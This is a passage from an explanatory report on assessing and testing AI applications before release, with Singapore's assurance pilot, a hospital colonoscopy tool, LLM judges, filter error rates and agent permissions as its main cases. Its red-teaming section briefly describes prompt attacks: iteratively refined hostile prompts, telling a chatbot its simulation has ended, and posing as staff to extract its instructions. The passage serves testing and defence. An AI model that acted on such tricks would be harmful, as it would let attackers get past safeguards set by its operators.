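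Rating the risks caused the most trouble, with 43% of responses naming it as a difficulty. The questions were open-ended and some were abstract. Officials also had to rate each risk as it would be with the planned safeguards in place, which meant guessing how well the safeguards would work. Participants said that officials "don't know what they don't know". Those with experience in risk management, data or IT found the questions easier.

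The trial gives little evidence about dangerous uses. Only two of the 43 received a high rating. Fourteen went beyond the first three sections, but none finished every section or obtained the legal review. The Digital Transformation Agency suspects that some officials gave low ratings because they did not recognise the risks. That would be a serious flaw, because a project can leave the process early if its self-assessed ratings are low. The survey covered only people's opinions of the process, and nobody checked whether the ratings were right or whether the assessments prevented any harm.

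The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) announced the findings that November, along with plans for a revised tool. Under its current guidance, *Inherent risk assessment*, officials should rate the risk before any new safeguards and choose the higher rating when they are unsure or disagree. The highest single rating becomes the rating for the whole use. Under that rule, a high rating for late cancers would send Changi's tool to a full assessment even if its other risks were low. According to Australian Government Architecture's *AI impact assessment tool*, an assessment is now compulsory for uses covered by the government's AI policy.

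### Which baseline to compare with

A rating shows which hazards need attention, but how much risk is tolerable depends partly on what would happen without the application. The table compares the London tool with four measurements of what human clinicians do. Percentages may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Source | What it counted | In line with guideline | Too early or unnecessary | Too late or missing |
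|---|---|---|---|---|
| London tool | Recommendations for 95 patients | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| London clinicians | Bookings for the same 95 patients | 79% | 7% | 14% |
| Two US teaching hospitals | When 452 patients had their colonoscopy | 29% | 58% | 13% |
| Austria, high-risk polyps, 2024 | Doctors' recommendations | 52% | 33% | 15% |
| US clinics for underinsured patients | Recommendations in 1,238 procedures | 72% | 25% | 4% |

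The two London rows come from Zecevic and colleagues, and the next row comes from Idouchi and colleagues. The Austrian figures come from *Time trends in post-polypectomy surveillance guideline adherence* (Zessner-Spitzenberg, Penz and colleagues, 2025), and the last row comes from *Colonoscopy Quality and Adherence to Postpolypectomy Surveillance Guidelines*.

Human results range from 29% to 79%, so a hospital that can choose any baseline can make almost any tool look good. It needs figures from its own clinics, and it has to measure the tool and the clinicians in the same way. The London comparison measured them differently, setting the tool's recommendations against the appointments that patients actually had. Seven of the 13 patients with too little follow-up had no appointment at all. For some of them, the doctor may have recommended the right interval and the booking then failed. The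 same could happen to a correct recommendation from the tool, so its real advantage is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

Overall accuracy can also mislead when the errors differ in kind. A tool could be right for 80% of patients and recommend too long an interval for the other 20%. It would be far more accurate than practice at the two US teaching hospitals, but it would delay more colonoscopies. A comparison with clinicians should therefore count intervals that are too long separately from those that are too short.

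A perfect score is a poor baseline, even for a tool whose mistakes could kill people, because experts do not fully agree on the right answer. It would mean that the tool's answers always matched those of whichever expert had marked the test. In the study of underinsured patients, two sets of reviewers agreed on the interval only 70% of the time.

Comparing a tool with no service makes sense only when people would otherwise get none. In the same clinics, 132 patients appeared from their records to be overdue for a colonoscopy. A tool that found half of such patients would help, as long as staff did not assume that everyone else was up to date. Changi's patients already have doctors who set their intervals, so the hospital could not defend a weak tool as better than nothing.

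### Who sets the threshold

Goh and colleagues think general guidance on what is "safe enough" is difficult because acceptable risk varies by organisation, sector and use. Until clearer standards emerge, they advise each organisation that uses an application to set its own threshold according to its appetite for risk, and to read through the failures by hand. The organisation also knows about protections that a test score doesn't reflect. For example, a chatbot that does badly against hostile prompts might still be fit for release if people have to log in with their real identity.

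McDermid and colleagues instead hold that the people affected, or representatives such as regulators, have to accept the trade-off between risks and benefits. This view is most persuasive when one party gains and another bears the harm. For example, a hospital that adopts a colonoscopy tool saves its doctors' time, but an error harms the patient whose cancer is found late.

AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?* reports that participants in the Singapore pilot wanted industry standards and hoped that two testers examining the same system would reach the same outcome. A shared method of measuring accuracy could achieve much of that, but it would not settle how accurate a tool has to be.

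Professional bodies sometimes set a numerical target. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy wants doctors to follow its guideline on intervals in 95% of cases, and Zessner-Spitzenberg and colleagues report that adherence in many countries is consistently lower. Requiring software to meet that target before release could leave patients worse off. The London tool, at 93%, would fail, and patients would be left with bookings that were right 79% of the time. But if a hospital sets its threshold just below whatever its tool scores, the threshold can't rule the tool out.

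A sensible compromise would let outsiders set limits on severe harms to patients and let the hospital decide about cost and inconvenience. Where no outside limit exists, the hospital can at least involve patients and clinicians from outside the project, and have someone other than the project's leader sign the decision. The hospital may not be free to make some of these choices where laws sort AI uses into risk classes.

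### Turning hazards into acceptance criteria

To test for a risk, a tester first has to define it as something measurable. In the Singapore pilot, MIND Interview, whose product screens job candidates, measured "unfair bias" with impact ratios, which compare how often the product selects people of different sexes and races. Changi Airport measured how often its chatbot refused requests it should have answered. AI Verify Foundation's *Risk Assessment and Test Design* lists these measures without pass marks, and the organisers did not ask to see the results. The follow-up programme asks participants to explain how they separated good results from bad ones.

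The table below assesses four hazards for a tool like Changi's. The numbers in the last column are illustrative. Health services often keep a table like this as a hazard log and update it throughout the product's life.

| Hazard | Possible cause | Severity | Safeguard | Acceptance criterion (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed polyp count: the tool reports too few adenomas | The model overlooks a specimen or misreads an abbreviation | High if the lower count lengthens the interval, otherwise low | Code compares the counts in the two reports and sends mismatches to a clinician | Count too low for at most 1 in 100 patients with three or more adenomas |
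| Wrong follow-up interval | The model misapplies the guideline or uses another country's | High if too long, moderate if too short | Ordinary code applies the guideline, and a clinician resolves any disagreement with the model | Too long for at most 1 in 200 patients, too short for at most 1 in 20 |
| Facts from another patient | Someone enters the wrong pathology report | High: two patients may get the wrong care, and one loses privacy | Code checks that the patient numbers and dates match before the model sees the text | The check stops all of 1,000 deliberately mismatched pairs |
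| Clinician over-reliance | The tool is usually right, so clinicians stop opening the reports | High, because errors of every other kind then reach patients | The screen shows the source sentence beside each fact | In a trial with planted errors, clinicians correct at least 90 in 100 |

The criteria have to be consistent with each other. If 20 in 100 patients have three or more adenomas and the tool undercounts for 1 in 100 of those, undercounts will affect 1 patient in 500. They will take up at most two-fifths of the 1-in-200 allowance for intervals that are too long, leaving the rest for misread sizes and misapplied rules.

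Tests would need to check the extracted facts as well as the final interval. AI Verify Foundation reports that Changi's tool sometimes gave the right recommendation after extracting a fact wrongly. This can easily happen, since counting three small adenomas instead of four does not change the American interval. But if the tool made the same kind of error with another patient and found only two of three adenomas, the interval would be wrong.

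Over-reliance matters because of the AND in the fault tree: a patient leaves with too long an interval only if the draft is wrong and the clinician misses the error. Suppose the draft interval is too long for 1 patient in 200 and clinicians catch 90% of these errors. One patient in 2,000 then leaves with an interval that is too long. If clinicians come to trust the tool and catch only half, the figure rises to 1 in 400, although the tool is no worse. The real figure could be higher, because the calculation assumes that the model and the clinician make mistakes independently, and a badly written report can confuse both.

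The limit on short intervals mainly protects people who never use the tool. A patient called back early may welcome the extra check, despite its small risks. Idouchi and colleagues cite an estimate that following the guidelines would reduce the follow-up colonoscopy workload by 33% to 39%, which would free many appointments for others. If a hospital counted only missed cancers among the tool's own patients, a tool that called everyone back within a year would appear safest.

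Goh and colleagues suggest using the first test results as a baseline to calibrate expectations. A team can learn from these results whether a limit is realistic, but it should set the final limits before the round of tests it uses to decide on release. Otherwise, it is likely to move the limits towards whatever the tool can already do.

A tool can be accurate overall and still do badly for one group. Nine of the 100 patients in the first London test needed a colonoscopy in three years. A tool that missed all nine and got everyone else right would have been 91% accurate. The London tool found all nine. At a second hospital, its overall accuracy was 93%, but it found only 10 of 12 such patients. With so few patients, the true detection rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 95%.

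The same test could not show whether the tool worked equally well across ethnic groups. Only two of the 100 patients were recorded as Black, compared with about 13% of the records the researchers sampled from. For a tool that reads text, the number of polyps may matter at least as much as ethnicity. Zecevic and colleagues cite a larger American study in which GPT-4o was less accurate for patients with four or more polyps than for those with one to three. A hospital can set a separate criterion for each group it has reason to worry about and collect extra cases until it has enough to judge whether the tool meets that criterion. If it cannot find enough, it can exclude that group from the context of use and have doctors set those patients' intervals without the tool.

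## Testing the application before release

Anyone who tests an AI application has to choose a risk, a metric that measures it, test data, and an evaluator (the person or program that grades the output). AI Verify Foundation calls these the four key choices in designing a test. For Changi General Hospital's colonoscopy tool, the risk might be that the summary undercounts adenomas. The metric could be the share of patients with three or more adenomas whose count is too low. The test data would be old reports for which a doctor has recorded the correct count, and the evaluator could be a short program that compares the summary's count with the doctor's.

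A metric's familiar name can hide what it measures. Testers often score how "faithful" an answer is to its source documents. AI Verify Foundation points out that one version of this metric checks whether the documents support each statement, while another checks only whether they contradict it. If Changi's tool writes that the bowel was well cleaned, and neither report mentions how clean it was, the statement fails the first version but passes the second. Off-the-shelf scores for summaries may also give every fact equal weight. A summary with seven of eight facts right would then score 87.5%, even if the wrong fact was the number of polyps.

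A test can also miss the risk that prompted it. A medical school at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore has a voice chatbot that plays a patient so that students can practise asking questions. AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* describes how the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested it. The school worried, among other things, that the chatbot might handle some accents and speech patterns less well. Knovel tested for bias by varying the speaker's tone instead, from warm to aggressive. The chatbot behaved the same whatever the tone, which Knovel counted as a lack of realism, but the school could learn almost nothing about accents from this result.

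### Four sources of test data

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with reference answers or marking criteria that anyone can reuse. Testers in Singapore's 2025 pilot used benchmarks for general risks such as toxic content, but not to check answers drawn from an organisation's own documents. IMDA's Starter Kit recommends no standard benchmark for biased decisions or leaked data, because both depend too much on the application.

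The testing firm AIDX tried general benchmarks on a public health chatbot run by Synapxe, Singapore's health technology agency. AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025) concludes that fixed or universal test sets are inadequate for a real application. AIDX sells adversarial testing, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but a second case supports it. The British firm Advai tested CheckMate, a WhatsApp service that checks suspected scams. Advai began with attack prompts from public collections, including 400 from two of them, and then had people write 386 prompts tailored to CheckMate, using doctored content and the small tricks that scammers use. According to IMDA, the tailored prompts were essential for finding weaknesses specific to CheckMate.

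Use-specific data comes from the application's own task and can be historical, like Changi's old reports, recorded from live use, or artificial. For a road safety chatbot, the firm Verify AI had a language model write questions from the document that the chatbot relied on. This method is quick, but it produces only questions that the document can answer. KnowOrNot, a free tool from Singapore's GovTech, tests how a model handles questions that its source material can't answer. It removes one piece of information at a time and checks whether the model still tries to answer.

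Every test question needs a settled answer. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* reports on tests of a legal research tool from the Singapore Academy of Law. In these tests, small changes in a question's framing could change the correct answer, so questions with too little context made the score unreliable.

Simulated cases cover situations that are plausible but rare in the records. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes a test of this kind on Changi Airport's chatbot. The firm Guardrails AI worked with the airport's staff to invent types of traveller, then used a language model to generate large numbers of questions those travellers might ask. Testers can also deliberately remove or corrupt details in real cases. Resaro did this to test an assistant that summarises suspected money laundering for bank investigators, and 100 of the 400 test cases had missing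 values, wrong numbers or contradictions. A hospital could delete the size of a polyp from a report and see whether the tool leaves the field blank or invents a size.

In adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, people or programs try to make the application fail. A program from the firm PRISM Eval sent Changi Airport's chatbot a hostile prompt, had a language model score how unsafe the reply was, and rewrote the prompt to get a more unsafe reply. Knovel's testers told the simulated patient that the simulation was over, or posed as quality-assurance staff who needed to see its instructions. Attacks also have to suit the setting. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance* (2025) describes tests of a customer service chatbot from the firm Fourtitude that covered religion, race, politics and royalty. Staff can also be attackers, so one manufacturer had testers try to extract trade secrets from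 a chatbot that only its employees use.

Simulated and adversarial tests are good at finding faults but poor at measuring how common those faults are. If a chatbot fails on 5% of the hostile prompts that PRISM Eval's program has refined, it will probably fail far less often for ordinary travellers. Measuring the failure rate in ordinary use requires a random sample of ordinary cases.

### The Singapore pilot and what followed

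The Global AI Assurance Pilot, which AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launched in February 2025, shows how organisations test AI applications in practice. The Foundation matched 17 organisations with 16 testing firms. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other jurisdictions. Each application had to be live or about to go live, and an outside firm had to test it. Nine applications were already in full use and seven were open to a limited group, so most testing happened after people had started using the product. Twelve applications served an organisation's own staff, and twelve had a person checking the output.

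Inaccurate or incomplete output was the most common concern, followed by unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use, which each came up for at least nine applications. Unfair bias and damage to reputation each came up for at least five.

Ten of the tests used simulated cases, nine used use-specific data, seven were adversarial, and apparently five used benchmarks. Many combined several of these. Language models and human reviewers were the most common evaluators. One graded 14 of the 17 applications and the other 13, but the pilot report's text and table are inconsistent about which was which. For grading, nine or ten tests used fixed rules, five used statistical measures of similarity between texts, and four used smaller models.

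Participants spent so long deciding what to test that they had little time left to run the tests. Most used a few hundred test cases, but PRISM Eval and Verify AI used tens or even hundreds of thousands. Many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and a few needed hundreds of hours.

Thirteen of the 17 named finding or creating test data as a major difficulty, and no other problem came up more than five times. Changi, for example, had plenty of old records, but someone with medical training still had to review them and mark the right answers. Many participants underestimated how much of their experts' time this would take.

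The organisers never saw the test results, so the pilot shows what testers did, but not how many applications failed, whether simulated cases exposed more faults than benchmarks did, or whether 100 hours was enough to find the serious faults. Its advice rests on the impressions of the participants, about half of whom sell testing.

The follow-up programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, has run since July 2025, according to AI Verify Foundation and IMDA. By May 2026, AI Verify Foundation (2026) counted 30 tested applications from 14 sectors, apparently including the pilot's 17. The 13 newer ones include a second Changi General Hospital tool, which looks up treatment guidelines for junior doctors, and a chatbot that offers children early emotional support.

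The medical school's chatbot, one of the 13, shows why testers have to repeat a test after every repair. After Knovel's first round, the developers made changes. The chatbot then resisted hostile prompts better, but its handling of English and Chinese became less stable. The project took Knovel 30 days, largely because its staff tried so many combinations by hand.

IMDA used lessons from the pilot to write its Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines. Version 1.0, from January 2026, covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions (which the 2025 draft left out), undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to hostile prompts. IMDA asks organisations to set their thresholds first, then test the application's final output, test its parts, and review the failures. They may adjust a threshold afterwards, but only with evidence and a written record. IMDA also recommends rerunning all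 the tests after any change to the system prompt, since fixing one kind of failure can cause another.

A team that keeps adjusting its prompt until the application passes the same 100 cases may end up with a prompt that suits only those cases. SoftServe, which tested Changi's tool, suspected that this might have happened there. The usual precaution is to set some cases aside and use them only once, for the release decision.

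### Testing inside the pipeline

Before the pilot, Changi had graded its tool with an open-source metric for summary quality. The hospital wanted to know whether that metric matched expert judgement well enough to replace manual checking. SoftServe instead split the tool's job into extracting facts and making a recommendation, and designed the five tests that AI Verify Foundation describes.

| Test | What SoftServe compared | What a failure suggests |
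|---|---|---|
| A | The tool's eight facts with the experts' facts | The model misread a report |
| B | The tool's recommendation with the experts' recommendation | The patient would get the wrong interval |
| C | The tool's facts with each other | The model contradicted itself, for example by giving a size for the largest adenoma after finding none |
| D | The tool's recommendation with the American guideline, written as code | The model misapplied the guideline |
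| E | The experts' answers with each other | The reference answers contain a mistake |

The team can use the combination of test results to locate a fault. The patient with three small adenomas should return in three to five years. If the tool finds only two adenomas and recommends seven to ten years, it fails tests A and B but passes D, because that interval is right for two adenomas. The team should then work on how the model reads reports. If the tool finds all three and still recommends seven to ten years, it passes A but fails B and D, and the team should look at how the model applies the guideline. An evaluator given only the final recommendation could not tell these two cases apart.

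Test A can also expose faults that test B misses, such as the cases where Changi's tool made the right recommendation based on a wrong fact.

SoftServe ran the tests on about 100 anonymised pairs of reports. The work took the two teams around 30 hours, and computing costs were low. The scores are confidential, but some of the problems are public. The code for the guideline did not cover a few unusual cases, so a disagreement in test D could come from an error in the code rather than in the tool. The reasons behind some recommendations were also unclear.

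SoftServe never ran test E. Hospital staff and medical experts prepared the reference answers, and SoftServe then converted them into a machine-readable format, apparently with a language model's help. An error at either stage would make a correct summary look wrong or a wrong one look right. Checking that the reference answers agree with each other takes little effort and makes sense to do first.

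Applications that use retrieval need a separate test of the search component. IMDA compares retrieval to an open-book exam, in which a student can fail by opening the wrong chapter or by misreading the right one. Testers measure the search with recall (the share of needed passages that it found) and precision (the share of found passages that were needed). If an answer depends on four passages and the search returns ten, including three of the four, recall is 75% and precision is 30%. IMDA suggests improving recall first, because models are fairly good at ignoring irrelevant passages but cannot use a passage they never receive. Testers then check whether the retrieved passages support each statement in the answer.

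Another method is to remove one part of the application and run the same cases again. For instance, a team could switch off an input filter to see how many hostile prompts the rest of the application stops.

Seeing how an application works internally helps testers who attack it as well as those who examine it. Advai's team learned how CheckMate passes work from one step to the next and used this to refine its attacks. But in four of the pilot's 17 cases, testers complained that they could not trace what happened between input and output.

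### How many cases are enough

Suppose an application fails in a proportion *p* of cases. The chance that it gets one random case right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it gets *n* independent cases right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have probability *C* of seeing at least one failure, a tester therefore needs

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

cases, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this formula to four failure rates.

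| True failure rate | Chance that 100 cases include a failure | Cases for a 95% chance | Cases for a 99.99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 299 | 917 |
| 1 in 200 | 39% | 598 | 1,838 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 2,995 | 9,206 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 29,956 | 92,099 |

The published guidance understates how many prompts it takes to find rare failures. In a guest article for the pilot report, Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, wrote that testers need about 10,000 prompts per risk to be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. IMDA repeats the figure in the Starter Kit. The correct number is about 92,100. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is about 63%. Mohiuddin may have divided one by the failure rate, which gives the number of prompts that will produce one failure on average. The correct number strengthens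 his conclusion that nobody can find rare failures by brute force alone.

By the same formula, if an application gets all *n* cases right, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. A perfect score on Changi's 100 pairs of reports would still have been compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3%.

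One illustrative criterion in the previous section was that the interval should be too long for at most 1 patient in 200. To show this with 95% confidence, the hospital would need about 600 patients without any such error. Another criterion allowed a low count for at most 1 in 100 patients with three or more adenomas. Showing this would take about 300 such patients, again without an error. If they make up a fifth of all patients, a random sample would have to include about 1,500 people, so it would be easier to search the records for patients with three or more adenomas.

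A test that allows no failures will also reject good tools. If the true rate of overlong intervals is 1 in 400, half what the criterion allows, the tool has only a 22% chance of getting through 600 patients without an error. The hospital can reduce this risk by enlarging the test and allowing some failures. With one failure in *n* cases, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so about 950 patients with at most one error would support the same claim.

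IMDA suggests testing with at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a broad one. This is enough for a first look at where an application fails, but it is weak evidence of a low failure rate. Fifty tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 6%, and 200 with a rate of 1.5%.

These figures assume that the cases are independent and come at random from the application's real work. Ten rewordings of one question do not count as ten cases, and running 100 reports ten times each is not the same as testing 1,000 reports. Repeated runs are still useful, because a language model can answer the same input differently each time. In three of the pilot's cases, testers struggled to get repeatable results. IMDA recommends reporting the worst run as well as the average, and repeating only the borderline cases if money is short.

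### Language models as judges

A program that can compare two numbers still cannot decide whether an email to a bank's client amounts to improper investment advice. Human experts can decide this, but hardly for thousands of emails. Many testers therefore use an LLM judge, a large language model that grades the application's output by following a set of marking instructions. In a guest article for AI Verify Foundation, Leigh Bates of PwC, a consulting firm that sells such tools, argues that judges are fast and cheap and, unlike people, never get tired.

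IMDA warned in January 2026 that an AI judge may favour longer answers, grade the same answer differently on different runs, or misjudge the subtleties it is supposed to check. A judge that compares two answers can also favour the one shown first, which testers can detect by swapping the order. IMDA adds that judges may not yet be good enough for subjective topics, on which human graders often disagree. Fine-tuning a judge to grade a single quality, such as toxicity, tends to make it more consistent but less useful for anything else.

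A judge may also share the application's blind spots if both use the same model or closely related models. Bates lists this risk but reports that PwC has not seen it in its own assessments.

Testers in both the pilot and the sandbox used judges widely. In the pilot, nearly every tester used one, and most of them compared its grades with those of human experts, a step known as calibration. The published accounts describe these comparisons but do not give error rates, so a new team has to measure its own judge's accuracy on its own task.

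Shahul E.S. of Ragas, a company that makes evaluation software, recommends grading only one to three qualities of each answer, and using pass or fail where the boundary is clear. The experts should also write down the reasons for their grades, which can be used to improve the judge's instructions. Experts have to settle their disagreements first. If two doctors agree only 70% of the time, and the tester counts a judge's grade as correct only when it matches both, the judge can score no higher than about 70%.

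Calibration produces two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. With both, a tester can correct the failure rate that the judge reports:

estimated failure rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 8% of outputs, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The formula gives a true failure rate of 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. In 1,000 outputs, 40 would then be real failures, of which the judge catches 32 and misses eight. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 960 good outputs, which is 48. That makes 80 flags, or 8% of outputs, which is twice the true failure rate, and most of those flags are false alarms. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests.

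The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on the calibration behind it. If experts checked 100 acceptable outputs and the judge passed 95, its true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.89 to 0.98. With 8% of outputs flagged, a specificity of 0.92 would mean no real failures, while 0.98 would put the failure rate at about 8%. One hundred expert grades are therefore too few to distinguish these two cases. Sensitivity is even harder to measure because it requires outputs that fail. At a failure rate of 4%, a random sample of 100 outputs would contain only about four failures, so testers may have to plant errors or search for past failures.

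Judges are least useful for measuring rare, severe failures. If 5 in 1,000 recommendations are dangerously long, the judge in this example would flag four of them along with about 50 good ones, so the number of flagged cases would not show the failure rate. The judge could still save work as a first screen, with a doctor reading all the flagged cases, but this would miss the fifth dangerous recommendation. The doctor would also have to read a sample of the unflagged cases to estimate how often the judge misses dangerous ones.

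Testers can sometimes avoid needing an automated judge by changing the application's output. Once Changi's staff had made the tool return labelled facts, SoftServe could do the comparison with ordinary code instead of having a judge grade the summary. This works for counts, dates and fixed rules. A person or a judge still has to assess tone, cultural offence and the completeness of a long answer, and IMDA wants human experts to check a sample of the judge's work, especially when the stakes are high.

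### Inputs nobody sampled and effects over time

The rule of three applies only to cases like those in the sample. If Changi tests its tool on last year's reports and then hires a pathologist who uses different abbreviations, the old failure rate may no longer apply. AI Verify Foundation concedes that 100 documents could not capture the variety in the hospital's reports. Simulated and adversarial cases widen the range, but someone still has to think of each situation or build a program that can find it. Earlier results also may not apply to a new version of the model, which is one reason to keep testing after release.

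Most of these tests also examine outputs without the people who will act on them. For example, testers cannot use a set of old reports to measure whether clinicians rely too much on the application. That takes a trial with planted errors. Testers can check in an afternoon whether the replies of the chatbot for children's emotional support are kind and suitable for a child's age, but only months of use could show whether a lonely child who talks to it every evening will confide less in parents and friends.

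## Filters, permissions and human review

When tests show that an application sometimes fails, its builder can fix the faulty part or add a safeguard to keep the failure from reaching anyone. Every kind of safeguard misses some failures, so most applications use several.

| Safeguard | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower task | A request | An answer, or a refusal if the request falls outside the task | Nobody notices that a case falls outside it |
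| Input filter | A user's text or a document | The same text, an edited version or a block | The harm depends on context that the filter lacks |
| Output filter | The model's answer | The answer or a block | A wrong answer looks ordinary |
| Approved sources | A question and a fixed set of documents | An answer with citations, or no answer | The documents don't cover the question, or the model misreads them |
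| Rule-based check | Facts in a fixed format, such as a polyp count | A pass or an alert | Nobody wrote a rule for the case, or a wrong fact satisfies the rule |
| Permission limit | An agent's attempt to read or change something | Access or denial | The agent does harm with the access it has |
| Confirmation | An action that an agent proposes | Approval or refusal | People approve without reading |
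| Human review | A draft and the evidence behind it | A corrected draft | The reviewer trusts the draft or has no time to check it |

### Narrow tasks, approved sources and fixed rules

Narrowing the task is often the easiest safeguard, because a tool that never recommends a drug dose needs no check on doses. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidelines for organisations that use AI agents, describes how Bank of Singapore narrowed the task for its agents. The agents read tax submissions and company reports and draft a memo on where a client's wealth came from. They run only when a fixed workflow calls them, and make no decision about the client. Staff check the memo because it can still be wrong.

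Developers can restrict a model to answering from approved sources. One retail chatbot among AI Verify Foundation's test cases, for example, answers only from the company's own approved questions and answers. A restricted model may not find enough evidence to answer, and its answer can be wrong even when a source supports it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Their research assistant, CORA, answers questions about skin disease from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. After up to three rounds of searching, it had found enough evidence for only 2,207 of 4,855 questions. Physicians then rated the citations for 192 answers. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least one citation supported its answer and 65.8% of the time when none did.

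IMDA generally prefers rule-based checks to prompt instructions, which a model may not follow. It makes an exception for risks that take too many forms to list, such as harmful content, where a model-based filter can work better.

### The two error rates of a filter

A filter can miss a hazardous request or flag a harmless one. Suppose an application receives a million requests and 1,000 of them (0.1%) are hazardous. A filter that catches 95% of the hazardous requests will raise 950 correct alarms and miss 50. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 requests, it will raise 9,990 false alarms. Fewer than 9% of its alarms are correct, although both error rates sound low. For half the alarms to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of harmless requests.

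The consequences of a false alarm depend on what the application does next. If it sends every alarm to a person who spends two minutes on each, the 10,940 alarms will take about 365 hours to review. If it blocks every flagged request, 9,990 harmless requests go unanswered. A shopper may try again, but a nurse asking about the lethal dose of a drug may need the answer at once.

Real filters can wrongly stop more than 1% of harmless queries. *PGuard* (2026) reports that versions of its filter wrongly stopped, on average, between 3.7% and 5.1% of harmless text queries from real use. At 4%, a filter would wrongly stop about 40,000 of every million harmless queries. The rates were 0.6% or less for queries combining text with images or other media.

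General-purpose filters can also miss most of the hazards specific to a trade. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested four such filters on questions that people had used to try to make financial question-answering systems fail. Trained annotators had judged 5,898 of these questions unsafe under rules written for finance. The researchers, most of whom work at Bloomberg, also used 649 ordinary business questions that a filter should let through. They ran each filter with its default instructions and again with instructions expanded to cover the financial risks.

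| Filter | Unsafe questions caught (default) | Business questions wrongly flagged (default) | Unsafe questions caught (expanded) | Business questions wrongly flagged (expanded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 0.0% | 2% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 0.2% | 23% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 0.5% | 22% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 0.0% | 35% | 32.8% |

"Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a fund that tracks American shares, is harmless in most settings, but a financial firm that answers it may break the rules on investment advice. ShieldGemma with expanded instructions was almost the only setup that caught such questions, and it also flagged a third of ordinary business questions. Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that the filters had learned their makers' definitions of harm in training and that new instructions could not replace them. These filters are now old, and newer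 ones may adapt better.

A general filter might also block questions that are legitimate in a particular trade. An analyst, for example, may have good reason to ask whether a company has used child labour. Gehrmann and colleagues suggest answering questions like this with a disclaimer and reserving outright blocks for requests such as attempts to obtain inside information.

A filter's error rates on one test are therefore a poor guide to its error rates in another use. In *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 filters, the ShieldGemma models wrongly flagged safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. On Bloomberg's questions, ShieldGemma's default version did the reverse. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) examines filters that read a model's internal activity. These filters rarely blocked harmless requests on one benchmark, but blocked most of them in a set where each harmless request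 shared its topic with a harmful one. A builder has to measure both error rates on its own users' requests, including legitimate ones that sound dangerous. According to AI Verify Foundation, tests of Fourtitude's customer service chatbot also showed that builders can't simply copy filters from one product to another.

### When two safeguards fail together

A second filter helps only if it catches hazardous requests that the first one misses. The share that gets past both is the first filter's miss rate multiplied by the share of those missed requests that the second also misses. If each filter misses 5% of hazardous requests and their misses are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so 0.25% get through, or two or three of the 1,000 hazardous requests. If both filters fail on the same inputs, which is called a common mode failure, the second catches nothing that the first missed, and all 50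 get through.

Testers can measure how much two filters' misses overlap by running the second filter on the hazardous cases that the first one missed. This takes a lot of data. If the first filter misses 5% of hazardous cases, they need about 2,000 such cases to collect 100 misses.

Filters that miss many questions will often miss the same one by chance, so a shared miss does not prove that they have the same weakness. In the Bloomberg tests, a question about whether the Indian government was corrupt passed all eight setups. But given the four filters' default catch rates, about 54% of unsafe questions would get past all of them even if their errors were independent.

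Extra filters also add false alarms. Suppose an application blocks any request that either of two filters flags, and each filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. If their errors are independent, the application will block nearly 2% of harmless requests. So a second filter that differs enough from the first to catch what it misses may also make the application refuse more legitimate requests.

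Safeguards can also fail together because of something outside them. McDermid and colleagues call this a common cause failure and give the examples of a flood and a loss of cooling. In a colonoscopy tool, a scanner that drops the last page of a pathology report could cause such a failure. The model, a second model checking it and the code comparing polyp counts would all work from the same incomplete text. A clinician might notice the missing page by opening the original report, but not by reading only the summary.

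### What an agent may read and do

An agent can do harm through its actions as well as its answers, so its safeguards also have to control its access to other systems. Singapore published its agent framework in January 2026 as a best-practice guide, according to the law firm CMS in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* (2026). It released a revised version in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

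IMDA asks organisations to give each agent only the tools and data that its task needs, a principle known as least privilege. If Changi's tool could also book colonoscopies, it might need to read one patient's reports, see the clinic's free slots and propose an appointment, but it would not need to read other patients' records or cancel their bookings. IMDA wants the software around the agent to enforce these limits. An agent without access to the cancellation function cannot cancel a booking, even if it tries to follow a hidden instruction to do so.

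Each agent should also have its own verifiable identity, linked to a supervising agent, a person or a department responsible for it. Records should show whether the agent acted on its own or on someone's behalf, and a central register should list every agent and its permissions. Permissions should cover a limited task, expire after a set time or session, and not be transferable to other agents. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems don't handle some cases well, such as when one agent serves several people with different permissions or starts other agents.

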